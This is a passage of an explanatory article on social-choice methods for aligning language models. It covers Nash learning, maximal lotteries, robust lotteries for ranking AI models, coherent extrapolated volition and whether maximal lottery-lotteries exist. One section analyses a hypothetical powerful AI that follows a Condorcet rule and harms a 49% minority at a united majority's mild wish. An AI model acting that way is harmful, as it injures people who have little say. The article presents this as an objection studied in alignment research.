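| The same people, without green | Blue, nearly always | Blue, nearly always |
| Three people in a balanced cycle | One arbitrary colour, always | Each colour about 33% of the time |

In the first two rows, adding green, which nobody ranks first, reverses RLHF's choice but not self-play's. However, blue is the Condorcet winner in both rows. A third option that completes a cycle can change a maximal lottery too, so the experiment does not show that the method is immune to irrelevant options in general. It also used only one prompt and three one-word answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well pairwise choices reveal what people want, and that the right response depends on context.

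### What Nash learning can and cannot guarantee

How often a model trained this way would vary its answers depends on how common majority cycles are. Liu, Long and colleagues proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that no reward model can represent preferences that contain a cycle. Under a broad family of random rankings, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Without a penalty or ties, Nash learning mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches 0 under the same assumptions. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences.

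A maximal lottery mixes responses because majorities form a cycle, however, so even a large minority's preferred response may get no probability. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that if slightly more than half of people prefer one of two responses, RLHF and Nash learning both choose that response every time. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied changing the game's payoffs by transforming the comparison probabilities. They found that many transformations still select a Condorcet winner, but that no smooth transformation can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches the spread of people's preferences.

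Nash learning has a firmer advantage in average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method's distortion, the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter β says how reliably the user picks the response they like better. The distortion of Nash learning is then at most

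(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so users get at least 39% of the best possible average. No method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee more. The distortion of RLHF is at least roughly β when β is large, and it can grow exponentially with β when the model must stay close to its original behaviour.

To prove the bound, suppose a user gets utility u from one response and v from another. The chance that they choose the first, minus the chance that they choose the second, is at most 2β(u/4 − kv), where k = (1/(1 + e^−β) − 1/2)/β. Draw the first response from the maximal lottery and the second from the policy with the highest average utility. Averaged over users and draws, this difference is the lottery's expected margin over that policy, which is at least zero because the maximal lottery is unbeaten. The lottery's average utility is therefore at least 4k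 times the highest possible average, which gives the bound of 1/(4k) above.

This guarantee covers the population as a whole, but a particular group of users may do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to many overlapping groups at once by letting the model answer differently depending on the user's groups. Brodkey et al. tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

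Some of the loss is unavoidable because a comparison records little about how strongly someone feels. Vojnović gives an example with three AI agents that learn from one another. One has a quarter of the influence and prefers the first response by 6 units of reward. The other two share the remaining influence and prefer the second by 1 unit. Adding up the weighted rewards favours the first response, 1.5 (0.25 × 6) to 0.75 (0.75 × 1). With comparisons, the strong preference counts for at most a sure win, which is 0.5 above an even chance. The mild preferences give the second response a 73% chance of winning, which is 0.23 above an even chance. The second response therefore wins, 0.17 (0.75 × 0.23) to at most 0.125 (0.25 × 0.5).

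Near-copies are also a concern, since a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Maximal lotteries ignore exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, no matter how close they are.

### Choosing among AI models

Maximal lotteries can also pick out a set of top AI models without ranking them. On the website LMArena, users compare responses from two AI models, and the site uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead treat the AI models as candidates and find that the maximal lottery depends heavily on who votes.

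Their illustration has three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle. All margins in each group are 60 points. If English speakers are 49% of users, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 probabilities of about 49.5% each and model 2 about 1%. If they are 51%, it selects model 1 with certainty.

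Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the worst expected margin over a range of possible electorates. A parameter ρ sets how much weight may shift between groups. At ρ = 0 the result is an ordinary maximal lottery, and at ρ = 1 only the group with the worst result counts. Linear programming can still find the solution.

They grouped LMArena votes by the language of the prompt, and votes from a second dataset, HUMAINE, by the voter's ethnic group. On LMArena, the ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average in those data. The robust lottery at ρ = 1 spread its probability over four models from different companies. It raised the win rate in the worst-off groups on votes held back for testing, and modestly lowered it in the best-off groups. The gap between training and test win rates fell from about 6% to 2%.

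The robust lottery does not satisfy population-consistency, one of the main arguments for maximal lotteries. It also protects only the groups that the analyst defined.

### A majority that wants to do harm

A minority neglected by a chatbot gets answers it likes less, but the stakes are higher in proposals to let a very powerful AI act on the wishes of all humanity. The best known is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains, the AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only where most people, extrapolated in this way, would want the same things. For example, it would prevent killing if nearly everyone wanted not to be killed, but would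 leave pizza toppings alone if people could never agree on them.

A proposal of this kind still needs some way to weigh conflicting wishes. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post on LessWrong, considers an AI that uses a Condorcet-consistent rule. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Hurting them is then the Condorcet winner, so the AI does it, even though the majority barely cares and the minority cares enormously. Maximal lotteries are Condorcet-consistent, so the objection fully applies to them.

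According to the post, this outcome is less likely in ordinary politics, because persecuting 49% of the population risks a civil war, and a majority that barely cares would not vote to take that risk. This also weakens Garrabrant's comparison with war, since the side that wins this vote loses nothing, while even a side that is sure to win a war suffers losses.

A new calculation shows that the objection depends on the majority being united. Suppose voters must also choose between policy X and policy Y, and the 51% are split on this choice and care more about it than about harming anyone.

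| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 26 | X with harm, X, Y with harm, Y |
| 25 | Y with harm, Y, X with harm, X |
| 49 | X and Y tied, then both with harm |

Adding harm to either policy still wins a majority, by 51 to 49. But Y without harm beats X with harm by 74 to 26, and X without harm beats Y with harm by 75 to 25, so there is no Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery gives X without harm a probability of 48/51, Y without harm 2/51, and X with harm only 1/51.

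The 25 voters could undo this by ranking X with harm first, which would make it the Condorcet winner. They would probably want to, since X without harm is by far the most likely result and they prefer X with harm. The post makes the related point that extrapolation and clever AI advisers could make coordination easier and united majorities more important.

### Settling votes by chance

One reply is to make the majority's victory uncertain. Each person would have a delegate, and the delegates would negotiate knowing that if they failed to agree, a random draw would decide whose wishes count. The 51% would then face a 49% chance that the other side gets everything it wants. Since they have only a weak desire to do harm, they would give it up to get a compromise. According to the post, this is the most recently published version of coherent extrapolated volition, which borrows a "parliamentary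 model" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for weighing moral theories.

The post's counterargument is that this procedure rewards people who want to hurt others. In its example, Bill believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. If the negotiations fail, Bill's wishes have a small chance of deciding the outcome, so the other delegates will offer him concessions to accept a compromise. The more harm Bill wants to do, the more they will concede. Bill need not bluff, because he prefers the harmful outcome.

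Yudkowsky accepted this argument in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg with the observation. He supposes that 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good. If negotiations fail, an ordinary person can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concludes that negotiations should not start from a random draw. A reader of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* added that the same thing could happen with only five people, one of them a sadist.

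The problem comes from combining chance with bargaining. Under plain random dictatorship, Bill has only his own tiny chance of being drawn and nothing to bargain with. But the 51% would also get their way only 51% of the time. A robust lottery at ρ = 1 that treated the two sides as groups would hardly do better, because with only these two options it would toss a fair coin.

The post rejects allowing only proposals that make nobody worse off, because among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does will make someone worse off, and so will doing nothing. It attributes the problem to building an AI that does what a group wants, because no individual then has meaningful influence over what the AI wants for that individual.

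Multiplying utilities, as in Garrabrant's later posts, would take the minority's suffering into account, but the result depends on where each person's zero is set. Suppose the 51% get a utility of 1 if the AI does harm and 0.99 if it does not, while the 49% get 0 if it does harm and 1 if it does not. The product is highest if the AI never does harm. If zero instead means each person's worst option, the majority's utilities become 1 and 0, and the product is highest if the AI does harm with probability 51%. In Nash's bargaining theory, zero is what each person gets if talks fail. If failure leads to a random draw, people like Bill regain their advantage.

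## Maximal lottery-lotteries and the open question of whether they exist

Maximal lotteries ignore how strongly voters feel, and Garrabrant gives a small example in which this leads to a bad result. Three voters must choose either one of themselves as leader or anarchy. Each voter gets utility 1 from leading, 0 from being led by someone else, and ε from anarchy, where ε is between 0 and 1/3.

Anarchy beats each leader by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner and maximal lotteries choose it with certainty. But all three voters would rather pick a leader at random, which gives each of them an expected utility of 1/3. Garrabrant does not blame the rule for this, because no rule that uses only rankings can distinguish this case from one where anarchy is nearly as good as leading and would be the right choice.

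One reader objected that life under a hostile leader might be far worse than anarchy. However, 0 and 1 only mark a voter's worst and best options. A voter who prefers anarchy to a one-in-three chance of leading has an ε above 1/3, which the example excludes.

A similar example appeared in a 2020 LessWrong discussion of voting methods. Three parties would each plunder the other parties' supporters, and a fourth candidate would plunder everyone, slightly less effectively. The fourth candidate beats each party one-on-one but has the lowest total utility. In the discussion, "Scott", presumably Garrabrant, is credited with the point that the Condorcet criterion makes more sense if lotteries count as candidates. The discussion also includes a proposal to play the zero-sum game behind maximal lotteries with lotteries as the moves, which has the same structure as Garrabrant's 2022 proposal.

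### Lotteries as candidates

A lottery-lottery is a probability distribution over lotteries. We first draw a lottery, then draw an option from it. To compare two lottery-lotteries, we draw a lottery from each, and a random voter chooses the one that gives them the higher expected utility. One lottery-lottery dominates the other if voters choose its lottery at least as often as the other's. A maximal lottery-lottery dominates every other lottery-lottery.

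A voter's utility for each candidate is enough to work out their preferences among all lotteries, so voters don't need to rate every lottery. It is unknown whether they would gain by exaggerating these utilities, as they can under rules that add up scores.

Voters average over the second draw but not over the first, and both stages are necessary. Without the second, only single candidates compete, which brings back maximal lotteries and anarchy. Without the first, the group would have to settle on one fixed lottery, and majorities can always find a better one. For example, drawing each leader with probability 1/3 loses by two votes to one to a coin toss between the first two. Fixed lotteries can also form a cycle:

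- (0, 0.6, 0.4) beats (0.6, 0.4, 0)
- (0.4, 0, 0.6) beats (0, 0.6, 0.4)
- (0.6, 0.4, 0) beats (0.4, 0, 0.6)

### Solving the example

The following solution is a new calculation. If we set anarchy aside for now, a lottery divides a total probability of 1 among the three voters, and each voter supports the lottery that gives them the larger share. This is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two officers divide equal forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. In *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, the last of his four posts, Garrabrant points out that finding a maximal lottery-lottery always amounts to a game of this kind. Each voter is a battlefield, and the force sent there equals that voter's expected utility under the lottery.

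With three voters, a good strategy makes each voter's share equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2/3. One way to do this while keeping the sum of the shares at 1 is to choose two of the divisions (0, 1/3, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (2/3, 0, 1/3) at random and mix them in a random proportion.

Suppose a rival lottery gives some voter an expected utility of u. If u is at most 2/3, the voter's share is larger than u with probability 1 − 3u/2 and smaller with probability 3u/2, so this voter contributes an expected margin of 1 − 3u. If u is above 2/3, the margin is −1, which is still more than 1 − 3u. Over all three voters, the expected margin is therefore at least

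3 − 3(u₁ + u₂ + u₃).

If the rival assigns probability r to anarchy, the three utilities sum to 1 − r(1 − 3ε) and the margin is at least 3r(1 − 3ε), which is zero when r = 0 and positive otherwise. This lottery-lottery is therefore maximal and beats every lottery that includes anarchy. With ε = 0.2, it beats certain anarchy by an average of 1.2 votes out of three. Each voter leads with probability 1/3.

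### Lottery independence and the lottery Condorcet criterion

Garrabrant argues for the proposal mainly on the basis of a new axiom, lottery independence. Suppose a new candidate is added who stands for a lottery over the existing candidates, so that if the new candidate wins, the lottery picks the actual winner. The axiom requires that this addition not change any existing candidate's chance of being elected. It strengthens cloning-consistency, since the new candidate is like a clone of an existing candidate who is chosen at random after the election.

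Maximal lotteries fail this test in the leadership example. If "a random leader" is added to the ballot, it beats anarchy by three votes to none and each named leader by two to one, so the result changes from anarchy to a random leader. Maximal lottery-lotteries pass because every lottery is already on the ballot.

Maximal lottery-lotteries give up the Condorcet criterion, which Garrabrant replaces with a weaker one. A lottery Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every lottery over candidates in a one-on-one vote by expected utility, and the new criterion requires that such a candidate win for certain. Anarchy is a Condorcet winner but not a lottery Condorcet winner, so the new criterion does not require it to win.

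However, the new criterion does not always favour an option that everyone prefers to a random leader. If ε is between 1/3 and 1/2, all three voters prefer anarchy to a random leader, but anarchy is not a lottery Condorcet winner. A coin toss between two leaders gives two voters an expected utility of 1/2, so it beats anarchy by two votes to one.

The proposal is also still a form of majority rule. An option that more than half of voters like best is a lottery Condorcet winner, because those voters prefer it to any other lottery. A united majority that mildly prefers to harm everyone else would therefore still get the outcome it wants.

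Garrabrant conjectured that maximal lottery-lotteries are the only rule that satisfies population-consistency, lottery independence and the lottery Condorcet criterion. He later doubted that they satisfy population-consistency. If two electorates choose the same lottery-lottery, their union chooses it too. But two electorates can choose different lottery-lotteries that give each candidate the same overall chance of winning, and then their union is not guaranteed to keep those chances. He suggested that the conjecture might still hold with a weaker form of consistency or a stronger form of participation.

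### Why ties make existence difficult

The minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists because the number of candidates is finite. But there are infinitely many lotteries, and infinite games may have no equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, every strategy, even a randomized one, is beaten by some other strategy.

Infinite games have equilibria if the set of moves is compact (roughly, bounded and including its own edges) and payoffs change continuously. The set of lotteries is compact, but the payoffs jump. Suppose there is one voter, and lottery A gives them slightly more utility than lottery B, so A wins by one vote. If A gets gradually worse for the voter, the result jumps to a tie and then to a loss by one vote. Auctions have similar jumps, since a slightly higher bid can change the winner. Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat searched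 the literature on such games but found no theorem they could apply.

A maximal lottery-lottery must exist if only finitely many lotteries are allowed, since the ordinary minimax argument then applies. Garrabrant suggests allowing only probabilities that are multiples of 1/n for some large n, which would make the rule usable without a general existence proof. He computed the result for three candidates and three voters, with no special coincidences among the voters' utilities.

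| Probabilities in multiples of | Competing lotteries | Chances of the three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 496 | 0.262, 0.415, 0.323 |
| 1/40 | 861 | 0.263, 0.417, 0.320 |

The candidates' chances barely changed, which is slight evidence that they converge as the grid gets finer. The underlying lottery-lotteries were much more complicated, with probability scattered over many irregularly spaced points. Garrabrant guessed that they approach a fractal. His intuition was that an equilibrium must balance many constraints at once, and that the edges of the set of lotteries cut it off where it would otherwise continue. The adjustments this requires would spread inwards like ripples reflecting off a wall.

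### Attempts at a proof

One reader of Garrabrant's post tried to construct a maximal lottery-lottery as the limit of a learning process. In each round, the process chooses a lottery-lottery that does well against all the earlier ones, with a bonus for spreading out its probability. No spread-out rival can keep beating the average of these choices by a fixed amount. The reader hoped the limit would be unbeaten too, but withdrew the proof after finding that margins of victory can jump in the limit.

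The reader's counterexample has three candidates and three voters.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

One lottery-lottery chooses with equal probability among X for certain, a lottery giving Y slightly more than 2/3 and Z the rest, and a lottery giving Z slightly more than 2/3 and Y the rest. Against X, it wins 2/9 of the votes and loses 4/9. Its wins come from voters 2 and 3, who each get slightly more than 2 from one of the mixtures. When the probabilities reach exactly 2/3 in the limit, those wins become ties and the losses remain, so the expected margin falls from −2/9 to −4/9. No spread-out rival close to X produces the larger loss before the limit, because a rival that departs from X at all loses voter 1's support whenever it meets X.

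Another reader considered a weaker claim, that there are lottery-lotteries whose worst expected margin is as close to zero as desired. The reader proved this on the assumption that every opponent has a "stably good response", a reply that almost ties with the opponent and still does so if the opponent changes slightly. Copying the opponent always gives a tie, but the copy may clearly lose if the opponent then changes slightly. The reader conjectured that every opponent has a stably good response, but did not prove it.

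### The counterexample

Garrabrant's conjecture that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists is false. A LessWrong commenter, with AI doing most of the work, found a counterexample with three candidates and 25 voters and gave a proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

| Voters | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
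| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The proof compares every lottery with the same five rivals. Three of the rivals are shifted towards another lottery by an amount that can be as small as necessary. The shift affects only voters who would otherwise be indifferent. Each rival has a weight, and the last column shows how a coin toss between X and Z does against it. The numbers in brackets are a lottery's probabilities of X, Y and Z.

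| Rival | Weight | Margin of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Z for certain | 57 | −1 |
| Z, shifted towards (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 4 | 7 |
| Coin toss between X and Z | 43 | 0 |
| Coin toss between X and Z, shifted towards Z | 26 | −1 |
| Coin toss between X and Y, shifted towards (0, 1/4, 3/4) | 6 | 9 |

Multiplying each margin by its weight and adding the results gives −57 + 28 + 0 − 26 + 54 = −1. The total is also −1 or lower for every other lottery. Only finitely many cases need checking, because a margin changes only where some voter switches between preferring the lottery and preferring the rival, and the 45 lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/8 cover them all.

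A maximal lottery-lottery would have an expected margin of at least zero against each rival, however small the shifts, so its weighted total would also be at least zero. But that total is an average of numbers that are all −1 or lower, a contradiction. The shifted rivals are like the larger numbers in the number-naming game, because whatever lottery-lottery the group picks, some shifted rival is close enough to a tie to win the votes it needs.

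A new calculation shows that the same figures also rule out the weaker goal of getting arbitrarily close to unbeaten. The weights sum to 136, so in the limit of small shifts, every lottery-lottery has an expected margin of −1/136 or lower against at least one of the five rivals. Its worst margin therefore can't approach zero, so the conjecture about stably good responses must also be false. A finer grid doesn't help for this electorate, because some lottery outside the grid always beats the grid's solution by about 1/136.

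The guaranteed loss is only about 0.03% of the electorate, so the result is a bigger problem for the theory than for practical use. Three of the four groups are also indifferent between two candidates, so the counterexample does not rule out Garrabrant's guess for electorates without such ties, like the one he computed.

### Weaker definitions and blurred electorates

One way to guarantee existence is to weaken the definition. A reader sketched a proof that there is always a lottery-lottery to which voters strictly prefer any given rival at most half the time. The standard definition also requires that they prefer the lottery-lottery at least as often as the rival. Without that requirement, the condition is so weak that even a candidate whom everyone likes best would need to win only half the time. The reader then suggested lowering the limit of one half as far as each electorate allows,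 which would make a unanimous favourite certain to win.

Another proposal blurs the electorate by replacing each voter with a continuous spread of voters with slightly different utilities. Ties between different lotteries then have probability zero, and its author argues that a maximal lottery-lottery exists. One could solve the election for smaller and smaller blurs. The candidates' chances approach a limit along at least one sequence of shrinking blurs, and any candidate who remains a lottery Condorcet winner after small changes to the electorate still wins for certain. But different sequences might lead to different limits, so lottery independence is not guaranteed.

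### Replacing majority comparison

The pseudonymous writer lorxus, in *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist* (2024), obtained an existence result by changing the definition of dominance. Under the new definition, one lottery-lottery dominates another if it gives a higher geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities. The geometric mean changes continuously with the probabilities, so it has a maximum.

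Garrabrant evidently replied that this does not prove the original conjecture, because it replaces the rule with Nash's bargaining solution. Maximal lottery-lotteries were meant to be the best version of majority rule, but under Nash bargaining a majority's favourite can lose. The first draw also no longer matters, since the geometric mean depends only on each candidate's overall chance of winning. In the leadership example, Nash bargaining gives each leader probability 1/3.

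In a second post, lorxus replaced population-consistency with "modularity". When two electorates merge, the result must be at least as good as letting either one decide alone, or letting one decide after drawing it at random in proportion to its size. Results are judged by the weighted geometric mean of the two electorates' utilities. The rule already maximizes a mean of this kind, so the axiom largely restates the rule and gives little independent reason to adopt it.

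Maximizing the product of utilities was also an existing voting rule, which Heitzig and Simmons (2020) had studied as the "Nash Lottery" in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. It is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the logarithms of voters' expected utilities, and they proved that the logarithm is the only transformation that gives groups power in proportion to their size. However, they also found that raising one option's rating can increase another option's chance of winning.

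Their own alternative, MaxParC, lets voters support a compromise if enough others do. A rating of 13, for example, means that the voter approves of an option if fewer than 13% of voters do not. The method then draws one ballot and elects the most widely approved option among those approved on that ballot. In over 2.5 million simulated decisions, voters' average satisfaction, on a scale from their worst option to their best, was about 61% under MaxParC, 67% under several common majority methods, and 57% under random dictatorship.

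A commenter on Garrabrant's proposal suggested combining this kind of proportional power with lottery-lotteries. In this variant, only lotteries that every voter likes at least as much as random dictatorship would compete. Any x% of voters could then guarantee their favourite at least an x% chance by giving it a utility of 1 and everything else 0. In the leadership example, only the even draw among the three leaders is left, so the variant chooses it directly.

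With two candidates, however, the variant is the same as random dictatorship, because any change in the odds makes one side worse off. It therefore gives up the majority's guaranteed win, which Garrabrant wanted to preserve. The restriction also doesn't remove the jumps at ties, so existence would still need a separate proof.
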